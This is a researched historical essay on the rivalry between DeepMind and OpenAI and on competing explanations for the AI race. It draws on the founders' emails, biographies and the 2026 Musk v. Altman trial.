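# The rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI and the origins of the AI race

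## The two laboratories, the people and the evidence

Google DeepMind and OpenAI build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build a general-purpose AI, and Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI's founders did not want Google to build advanced AI first, and they announced their laboratory, a nonprofit in San Francisco, on 11 December 2015. Almost seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public. The two laboratories now compete with each other and with newer rivals such as Anthropic and xAI for researchers, customers and computing power. Some accounts say this competition became so hurried because the laboratories distrusted one another, while others trace the hurry to money or to China.

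Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video-game designer, led DeepMind from the start. Larry Page co-founded Google and was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, invested in DeepMind early on, then co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its initial funding. Sam Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator when he and Musk planned OpenAI, and he is now OpenAI's chief executive. Greg Brockman came to OpenAI from the payments company Stripe and is now its president. Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead OpenAI's research.

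### What makes a competition a race

The founders of both laboratories hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A frontier laboratory is an organisation that builds AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. Such laboratories need a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

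A race is a competition in which a party hurries, or takes less care, because it expects a rival to get there first and thinks that would be bad. Two restaurant owners about to open on the same street are competing without racing if each opens when her kitchen is ready and tries to cook better than the other. But suppose one hears that the other will open in June, and believes that whoever opens first will keep the neighbourhood's regulars. If she therefore opens in May, before the inspector has checked the gas, she is racing, even if the rumour about June is false. Her motive doesn't have to be money. She might hurry to protect the diners if she were convinced that her rival would make them ill.

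A mistaken fear can start a race as easily as a justified one, so fear of DeepMind could have made OpenAI's founders hurry even if they were wrong about it.

### Three explanations and the order of events

Distrust between laboratories is the belief that a rival laboratory or its leader would misuse AGI or build it carelessly. If distrust started the race, the evidence should show private alarm about DeepMind before OpenAI was founded and before large sums were involved. It should also show that the founders acted before they had a product to sell or a market to lose, and that they discussed DeepMind's lead when they later sought capital.

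According to the commercial explanation, companies with large computing budgets and much to gain would have raced regardless of who ran the laboratories or what those people thought of each other. If so, technology companies should have been bidding for AI researchers before anyone at OpenAI voiced a fear. Spending should have jumped when technical results or sales showed there was money to be made, and it should have accelerated most sharply after ChatGPT.

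The third explanation is rivalry with China, usually in the form of the China framing, the argument that American or Western companies must build AI fast because China would otherwise lead. If this rivalry started the race, China should appear in the founders' reasoning or in government policy before the laboratories committed themselves. If the argument appears only after they were spending heavily, it may help explain why the race continues, but it cannot explain why it began.

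These are the main dates:

- November 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- December 2015: Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- March 2016: DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go.
- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invests $1 billion.
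- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Microsoft announces a further $10 billion for OpenAI.
- March 2023: Musk founds xAI.
- April 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

OpenAI existed for more than three years before it had a for-profit arm, which fits the distrust explanation. But by then Google had paid a reported $400 million or more for DeepMind, which had hardly anything to sell, and its motive looks commercial.

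Chronology can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one, since a fear that came first may have changed nothing. Several of the events also fit more than one explanation. Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk left the board after he proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla to compete with Google and his co-founders refused. He could have proposed this because he thought Google was dangerous, because he wanted the business for Tesla, or for both reasons. OpenAI's lawyers defended its turn to profit by arguing in court that the company had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They could have made the same argument whether OpenAI's leaders saw DeepMind as a threat to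 the world or to their business.

### Musk v. Altman

Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's early years comes from the lawsuit in which that argument arose. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, first sued in early 2024, and Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* dates the federal case to 5 August of that year. The defendants were OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk accused them of "stealing a charity" by turning the nonprofit he had funded into a business that made them rich. He alleged breach of charitable trust (diverting a charity's assets from their purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit to which one has no right).

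In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI maintained that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk wanted Altman removed and wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring, which had turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). He also sought damages, which most reports put at about $150 billion and The Decoder at $134 billion.

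The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The statute of limitations was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The resulting cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known far sooner because he had been so close to its early workings.

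The jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, the first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had missed the deadline, and the jurors were to skip the rest if they found that he had. Their verdict was only advisory, because the judge decides claims of this kind. She accepted it the same day and adopted it in a written order on 20 May. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026).

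Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Some headlines wrongly reported that he had already appealed. A party must usually wait until the whole case is over, and other claims in this one remained open, so on 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. As of August 2026, Mondaq reports, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit is in a different case, about trade secrets.

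The remaining dispute in Musk v. Altman is mostly about competition law. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for instance by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding its competitors. In June the judge expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before ruling. OpenAI has brought counterclaims, including one for unfair competition. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

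The verdict cannot settle why the race began. The finding that Musk's claims came too late does not mean they were false, and even a ruling on their substance would have concerned what OpenAI owed to a donor. Altman could have broken a promise to Musk and still have feared DeepMind, or kept every promise and been motivated by money. The jurors did conclude that whatever harm Musk suffered came before the deadlines, the earliest of which fell more than a year before ChatGPT, so in their view the commercial turn he complained of was already well under way when ChatGPT arrived.

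### How far to trust the record

For the history of the race, the exhibits matter more than the verdict. They include emails and text messages that the founders sent one another at the time, and OpenAI published further correspondence in 2024 and 2026. These messages are especially useful because the people writing them did not yet know how things would turn out. Tech Emails, an online archive of such documents, lists an email of 26 December 2018 in which Musk wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." He had left OpenAI's board ten months earlier and would not sue for another five years, so he probably did not write that line with a jury in mind.

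The people who selected these emails were trying to win a lawsuit, and parts of some emails are redacted. Nobody outside the case can tell how often the founders discussed salaries or China in the messages that neither side put forward. A subject's absence from the released emails is therefore weak evidence that the founders did not care about it.

Musk and OpenAI probably corrected each other's selection of evidence where they disagreed, but they did not disagree about DeepMind. It suited Musk to present OpenAI's founding as a charitable counterweight to Google, and it suited OpenAI to present Google as a rival so rich that no ordinary nonprofit could keep up. A formidable DeepMind helped both sides, and Google, which was not a defendant, had no occasion to object. The exhibits are therefore much better evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind than of whether they were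 right.

Musk was OpenAI's most important early donor, and in February 2016 Altman emailed him to ask for $20 million a year for three years. People who depend on a donor have a reason to share his worries, or to sound as if they do. The founders' claims to Musk about DeepMind are therefore more convincing where the founders also acted on them to their own disadvantage.

The testimony deserves more caution than the emails. Witnesses in 2026 were describing conversations up to eleven years old, and they had a lot at stake. Brockman's share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to SAN, and Musk owned a direct competitor. Altman told the court that he felt Musk "had abandoned us". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that each side accused the other of caring too little about AI safety. Such statements may be sincere, but they come from a quarrel that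 had been growing for years, so they are most reliable when a document from the time supports them. For example, Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports OpenAI's argument at trial that Musk himself had favoured commercial structures while he was still involved. One can check that claim against Musk's own emails.

The main books about the two laboratories rest largely on interviews, often with the same few people. For some events, interviews are the best evidence available, because the participants talked in person and left no written record. Agreement between the books does not always confirm an account, because two authors who describe the same conversation may both have heard about it from the same person who was there.

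## The case for distrust: DeepMind's sale to Google

Some of the earliest alarm about DeepMind, years before OpenAI existed, came from people who had helped to pay for it.

In 2010 Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman were looking for money to build AGI, and few investors took the idea seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher with a following among people who worried about the technology, introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the venture capital firm Founders Fund. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, describes how Hassabis prepared for a year and won Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investors. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also invested early and advised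 the company.

Thiel's reasons seem to have had little to do with safety. According to a review on the forum LessWrong of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream.

Musk invested in DeepMind out of a worry about AI that he got from Hassabis, whose laboratory he later came to fear. The two met in 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's fund and later had lunch in the canteen of the SpaceX rocket factory. Musk explained that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if civilisation on Earth collapsed. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats, since they might follow people to Mars. According to Isaacson (2023), *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of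 AI*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk said nothing for almost a minute and soon afterwards put $5 million into DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing".

Investing in a company to watch it can make sense if the company would carry on without the money, because the investor adds little to the danger and gets news of the company's progress and some access to its founders. But Musk's stake in DeepMind did not let him block a sale, and he stopped being a shareholder when Google bought the whole company. According to Metz and colleagues, he made a profit but was unhappy about the sale.

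DeepMind's founders had reasoned in much the same way, believing that they were the right people to build AGI because they understood its risks. But Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, the first of his lawsuits over OpenAI, repeats a report that one of DeepMind's investors remarked after a meeting with Hassabis that the best thing he could have done for the human race was to shoot him. The remark was presumably a joke, but it suggests that Musk was not the only uneasy investor.

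### The rival bids

Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind by the end of 2012, according to three people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. Page had seen a demonstration of DeepMind's system learning to play old Atari video games and wanted the company. He may have heard of it from Musk, who had described DeepMind to him a few weeks after the SpaceX lunch. The sale alarmed Musk, but the LessWrong *Book review* says that he had been boasting about his investment and that the boast may have helped prompt Google's purchase.

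Hassabis and his co-founders asked any buyer to bar military use of DeepMind's technology and to let an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not agree to these conditions. According to the *Book review*, Hassabis also objected that Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

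Musk learned of Google's plan only at the end of 2013. He and Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on Skype in an upstairs closet, trying to talk Hassabis out of selling to Google. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, as Isaacson reports.

It is hard to tell how serious this bid was. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, another review of Mallaby's book, counts Musk as a full participant in a bidding war with Zuckerberg and Google's founders. But Musk says in his state lawsuit only that he and Nosek "attempted to put together funding", and in his federal suit of August 2024, also titled *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), only that he tried to stop the sale. None of these sources gives a price. With Thiel no longer investing, Hassabis had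 reason to doubt that Musk could fund years of research even if he could buy the company.

Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Reported prices range from $400 million to $650 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put the price at more than $500 million that day, and Metz and colleagues later reported that Google offered $650 million. Efrati also reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to an ethics board. The founders' demand for oversight was therefore on record at the time of the sale, before AI safety had become a public concern. According to Isaacson, the board met only once.

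### Why DeepMind sold and why Google bought

The distrust explanation of the race requires only that the sale caused fear, because it gave a company people did not trust control of a laboratory that already worried them. It does not require the separate claim that fear caused the sale, meaning that DeepMind's founders sold, or Google bought, because they were afraid of what someone else would do with AGI. The first claim has to be tested against the reactions of outsiders, and the second against the motives of the buyer and the sellers.

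The founders' recorded motives are mostly practical. Hassabis disliked fundraising, which took time away from research, and the company was running into limits on what it could raise. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, according to the *Book review*. The *Book review* also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later managed, with difficulty, to raise enough money as independent companies, though Hassabis could not have known that in 2013. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits him with foreseeing that whoever could afford to stay in the race would win it. That may overstate his foresight, since Axios was writing twelve years after the sale, when Google's cash had plainly become an advantage.

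The sale also made the founders rich. Hassabis made $136 million, according to The Spectator. But if Facebook was offering the founders more, personal gain doesn't explain why they chose Google. Hassabis kept DeepMind's headquarters in London and got a parent company that could fund research that was not close to producing a product.

Safety concerns were mostly a reason not to sell. Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues write that he gave up on independence when large technology companies began paying huge sums for AI researchers and he decided he had no choice. He feared being outspent, which he could have feared even from a rival whose intentions he admired.

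There is a better argument that fear contributed to the sale. Hassabis hoped to make AGI safe by gathering the best researchers into a single team, like the Manhattan Project. Such a team would need more money and compute than a start-up could find, so he could have seen selling to Google as a safety measure, which may well have made the sale easier to accept. But no published account gives this as his reason for selling, and wanting to keep AGI safe in general is different from distrusting a particular rival. In 2013 DeepMind had hardly any rivals openly trying to build AGI.

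Google's reasons are less well documented, but they seem to have been commercial. Page liked DeepMind, Facebook also wanted it, and Google could afford it. Google's leaders may have worried about losing a promising acquisition to a competitor, but there is no published account of them buying DeepMind because they thought Facebook would misuse AGI.

DeepMind's founders wanted protection against whoever came to own their technology, including Google. This fear affected the terms of the sale and probably the choice of buyer, since Facebook refused the conditions. But the founders would very likely have sold anyway, because they needed money and compute that they could not get on their own.

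### What the sale did to Musk

The evidence that the sale caused fear is much stronger, though nearly all of it concerns Musk. He tried to prevent the sale, and when he failed he began to host dinners about ways to counter Google and promote AI safety. In May 2015 he met President Barack Obama alone to argue for regulation. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but he concluded that the president would not act. OpenAI was founded later that year.

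This order of events fits the distrust explanation well. Musk had believed since 2012 that AI might destroy humanity, but for most of that time he had done little about it except buy shares. When Google moved to buy DeepMind, he had a particular company and person to worry about, and he started trying to stop them.

But Musk's motives were mixed. In his state lawsuit he argues that Google's data from searches, emails and scanned books already made the company hard to compete with in 2014, and that AGI "would make competition nearly impossible". A businessman with no fears for humanity could make the same complaint. Musk also objects in the suit that Google could keep DeepMind's work secret, which is closer to a worry about safety.

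Mallaby offers a less flattering explanation. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, he writes that Musk was still bitter a year after DeepMind turned him down, and would rather have had no AI than AI built by someone else. Musk took to calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game of that name that Hassabis had once worked on. On this reading, Musk's distrust of Hassabis was largely resentment that began when he lost the bid.

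Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis resented Musk because he felt that Musk had listened to DeepMind's plans at the ethics board's meeting and then used them against him. Isaacson wrote with Musk's cooperation. The two biographers therefore lean towards opposite sides, so it is significant that they agree on the main facts: Musk tried to keep DeepMind out of Google's hands, failed, and went on opposing it.

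Musk's bid for DeepMind doesn't show whether he was frightened or jealous, since either feeling would have led him to make it. His appeal to Obama is better evidence of fear, because a man who only wanted to own the leading laboratory had little reason to ask for rules that would one day bind him too. But Musk had no AI laboratory in May 2015, so any rules would have fallen on Google first. He was probably both afraid and resentful. His resentment matters less to the origins of the race than it may seem, because someone who sincerely thinks a rival is dangerous will hurry just as much whether or not he also resents him.

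### The quarrel with Page

Musk traces his distrust to an argument with Page, who had been his friend for more than a decade and often put him up for the night. According to Isaacson, Musk said at one of his own birthday parties that AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct unless people built in safeguards. Page asked why that would matter, since machines surpassing humans in intelligence and even consciousness would simply be the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of being a "specist" ("specieist" or "speciesist" in other accounts), someone biased in favour of his own species. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

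Musk testified to a jury in April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

The published accounts disagree about when Page said it. Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, California. Metz and colleagues place it at his 44th birthday party, also in Napa Valley, in July 2015. Rivlin (2025), in *AI Valley*, dates a bitter argument between the two men to the summer of 2015. Musk has supported both dates. He gave the date as 2013 in his state lawsuit, but Roytburg reports that he spoke in court of a meeting in 2015.

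The later date has better support. Metz and colleagues interviewed two guests from the 2015 party, and they describe the fire pit where the men sat and the other guests who moved closer to listen. The earlier date seems to come from Isaacson alone. Musk's state lawsuit is poor independent confirmation because it follows Isaacson's text so closely that it puts quotation marks around his own one-sentence summary of Musk's argument. The lawsuit also has other dating errors. It calls Page the head of Alphabet before Alphabet, Google's parent company, existed, and it describes AlphaZero, a 2017 program, as one of DeepMind's initial developments.

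The two birthday parties were probably one event that somebody misdated, since both are set in the same valley and include the same unusual insult. But Musk and Page may have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson says Musk raised the subject almost obsessively on his visits to Page's house.

If the quarrel took place in 2013, it came before Musk heard that Google was buying DeepMind. Musk would already have distrusted Page, and the sale would have made that distrust urgent. This would help explain why he tried so hard to stop the sale and why he named Page in his appeal to Hassabis. But the insult could hardly have been the immediate cause of OpenAI, because Musk would have waited about two years after it before co-founding the laboratory. In the meantime he tried to buy DeepMind, held dinners and lobbied a president.

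If the party took place in July 2015, it came a year and a half after the sale and cannot explain Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind. His opposition must have come from his earlier conversations with Page, a general objection to Google, or a wish to own the company. The date puts the insult close to OpenAI's founding, which fits his testimony. But according to Musk's federal lawsuit, Altman had already suggested on 25 May that someone other than Google should build AGI first, and Musk agreed to a detailed proposal that Altman sent on 24 June. Musk had therefore accepted the idea of the laboratory before the party. Page's remark may still have strengthened Musk's resolve, since he did not commit money until November.

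Neither date supports what Musk literally told the jury, but both are consistent with his broader claim that he backed OpenAI partly because Page's attitude frightened him.

Page's attitude is harder to establish than Musk's reaction to it, because nearly everything known about Page's side comes from Musk or from people at the party, and the accounts differ in substance. In the account by Metz and colleagues, Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. By 2026 Musk's version was much harsher. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. The two accounts describe different views, since a person can expect humans to merge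 with machines without being content to see them die out. The harsher account is also the later one, and Musk gave it while he was suing OpenAI, the laboratory whose origins he was describing.

A rare statement from Page himself suggests that he did care whether humanity survived. In a 2014 TED interview, he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", as Fortune (2023) recounts. Page called this "a worthy goal", although he may have seen no conflict between supporting it and being indifferent to humanity's survival. The remark also means that a quarrel in 2013, if there was one, had not turned Page against Musk.

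Musk has given different accounts of what ended the friendship. He once called the insult "the last straw", and Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the 2015 party. But PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a September 2025 deposition in which Musk said that Page stopped being his friend because Musk had hired Sutskever away from Google. He repeated this at the trial. Both accounts could be true if Musk gave up on Page over the insult and Page gave up on Musk over Sutskever. In that case, the friendship ended partly because of OpenAI.

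## The case for distrust: the founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, and if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works", and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, contains most of their correspondence from the next nine months.

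Altman was writing to a prospective donor who already opposed Google, so the email alone cannot show how much Altman feared the company. But he did propose to beat a particular rival before the project had any staff, money or research plan.

### From a proposal to a laboratory

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Altman also wanted to delay a public letter on AI regulation until the laboratory was under way, because he expected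 more people to support it then. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Altman and Musk spent the autumn discussing money and control. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that Altman suggested in October that they start with $100 million. He and Musk would be the first members of a safety board, which would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November Musk proposed calling the laboratory Freemind, to suggest the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

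Later that month Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Musk thought they needed "a much bigger number than $100M" to avoid sounding hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. The founders announced that figure, but OpenAI (2024) later disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. The figure therefore reflected rivalry much more than the money they had. Musk's mention of Facebook suggests that he was worried about looking credible to recruits as well as about DeepMind.

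### Counteroffers and "extreme mental stress"

OpenAI launched on 11 December. At 11.30 that morning Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". At 12.15, with the announcement due at 1.30, Altman reported that Sutskever had just given his word. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

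Altman was passing on a rumour, though later evidence supports part of it. In February 2016 Brockman mentioned the numbers that Google "threw at Ilya". According to PC Gamer, Musk said in his 2025 deposition that Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, did everything they could to keep Sutskever, who changed his mind several times. All of this comes from OpenAI's side. Even if it is accurate, it is weak evidence that DeepMind distrusted OpenAI, because employers usually make counteroffers to star researchers whatever they think of the rival employer. The episode does show how OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind, which Altman thought was "planning to go to war".

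Musk's alarm grew after the launch. On 19 February 2016 he wrote to his co-founders that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% in two to three years, though it might not pass 50%. He cited only DeepMind's resources to support this estimate, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He wanted OpenAI to hire the best people in the world, work with "a high sense of urgency" and achieve something significant within six to nine months.

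Sutskever replied more calmly that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that top people mattered more than massive computer clusters. He expected a conventionally significant result in the time Musk had set, but thought a result that changed the field would take longer.

Two days later Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new recruits. Musk told him to go higher, since without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

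Brockman's email to Musk also listed what other companies were paying. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, about $1.25 million a year. Google was giving another researcher, Ian Goodfellow, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock, and Apple was offering $550,000 in cash. DeepMind had offered John Schulman, also a founding researcher, $250,000 in all, less than the $275,000 salary that OpenAI's founding team now received on top of Y Combinator stock. Musk's fear was about DeepMind, but the highest bids on Brockman's list came from other companies. Companies would have bid up researchers' pay even if Musk had never worried about Hassabis, as the commercial explanation predicts.

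At the 2026 trial, Brockman testified that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated". According to Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, the first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" As a defendant, Brockman had reason to make Musk look obsessive, but the emails support him. In another message from 2016, Musk called a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding "extremely alarming" and wrote that DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl while OpenAI was playing the Puppy Bowl.

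Altman's testimony dealt more with Google's strength than with Hassabis's character. Gold and Delouya report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that Altman almost did not start OpenAI because he thought Google was so far ahead. This suited OpenAI's defence that it had needed enormous sums to compete, but Musk had told the team much the same on launch day, when he wrote that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". If Google's lead nearly put Altman off, it cannot by itself explain why he went ahead. He could have been motivated by the belief that a Google victory would be bad, or by ambition.

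### Altman's argument for building AGI

Altman compressed an argument into the few lines he sent Musk in May 2015. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AGI.
2. So someone will build it.
3. It would be better if Google were not the one to build it first.
4. So we should build it.

Altman gave no reason for thinking that nobody could stop AGI. He could have pointed out that several rich companies wanted it and that a ban in one country would not bind the others. But even if nobody could prevent AGI forever, governments might have been able to delay it or make its builders take more care. Altman promised to support regulation, so he evidently saw some value in it, but he chose to start the laboratory first and publish the letter on regulation later. Musk's failure to persuade Obama that month gave him and Altman some grounds for pessimism. The belief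 that nobody can stop AGI is also partly self-fulfilling, because every group that starts building AGI for that reason makes it harder to stop.

If AGI is unstoppable, someone will presumably build it eventually, but to justify acting in 2015, Altman also needed Google to have a real chance of building it fairly soon. Musk's estimate of 10% would have been enough, since most people would go to great lengths to avoid a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. (DeepMind's failure to build AGI in the next three years does not refute that estimate.) Musk, however, overestimated competitors on principle. This habit is sensible for a company that loses little by preparing too hard, but it is more dangerous among laboratories that might neglect safety, because if each overestimates the others, all of them will hurry more than they need to.

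Whether it would be better for someone other than Google to build AGI depends on who builds it. The founders objected mainly to one company or person having so much power. But under the June plan, five unelected people would have decided the hard questions about how to use AGI, and by 2017 Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk himself could become a dictator. A nonprofit might still have been a better owner than a company with shareholders.

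In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) doubted that this was the right comparison. He did not want Google to take over the world, but he thought an uncontrolled AI that destroyed humanity would be far worse. If he was right, the founders should have asked above all which laboratory would be more careful. In the released emails from these months, they wrote a great deal about DeepMind's talent and its supposed wish to rule, but almost nothing about whether its researchers were careless.

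Even if AGI is coming and Google is the wrong company to build it, Altman and Musk should not necessarily have built it themselves, because a new competitor might make everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and OpenAI working without pressure would have a 10% chance. If OpenAI enters and each is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if the race makes both less careful and adds ten percentage points to each figure, the overall risk rises to 25%, so founding a safer laboratory can increase the danger. In this example, OpenAI reduces the risk only if the race adds less than five points.

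Musk seems to have been aware of the problem. Field reports that in April 2016 Musk told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that OpenAI's goal was safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

The best defence of Altman's conclusion is that other companies were already racing. Google and Facebook had both bid for DeepMind, and both were paying researchers enormous sums. One more laboratory might have sped up the race only slightly, and a careful one might have done some good. Altman's decision is therefore easiest to defend if the commercial explanation of the race is correct, in which case OpenAI's founding also mattered less to the race's origins.

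Anyone who distrusts a leading laboratory can make the same argument. Someone who distrusts Altman can replace "Google" with "OpenAI" and conclude that they should start their own laboratory. Every laboratory can believe that it is the most trustworthy, but at most one of them is right, and each newcomer gives the others another rival to beat. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies. This is a journalistic judgement that cannot be tested, but a faster boom is what one would expect if laboratories reason as Altman did.

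This reasoning can also weaken caution inside a laboratory. Brockman testified that when Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, Musk told staff that safety would not constrain his work on AI at Tesla. Musk said there was "no purpose" in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not, according to NDTV's *OpenAI President Claims Elon Musk Physically Threatened Him*. Brockman was recalling an opponent's words eight years later, so the wording may not be exact. But someone who expects careless rivals to win could easily conclude that his own care is pointless, even though that care was supposed to make his victory better than theirs.

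### Hassabis's objection to openness

OpenAI's founders proposed to prevent a monopoly on AI by sharing their work. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email congratulating him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and criticizing this plan. *OpenAI Email Archives* omits the sender's name, but a court exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Hassabis. He told Musk that open-sourcing AI, or publishing it for anyone to use and modify, was not a "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous", linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

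In the essay, Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test her AI until she is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and is faster because he skips testing. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her and give her a large enough lead. But if she publishes her research, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on his own AI while she is still testing hers, so the most careless person sets the pace for everyone.

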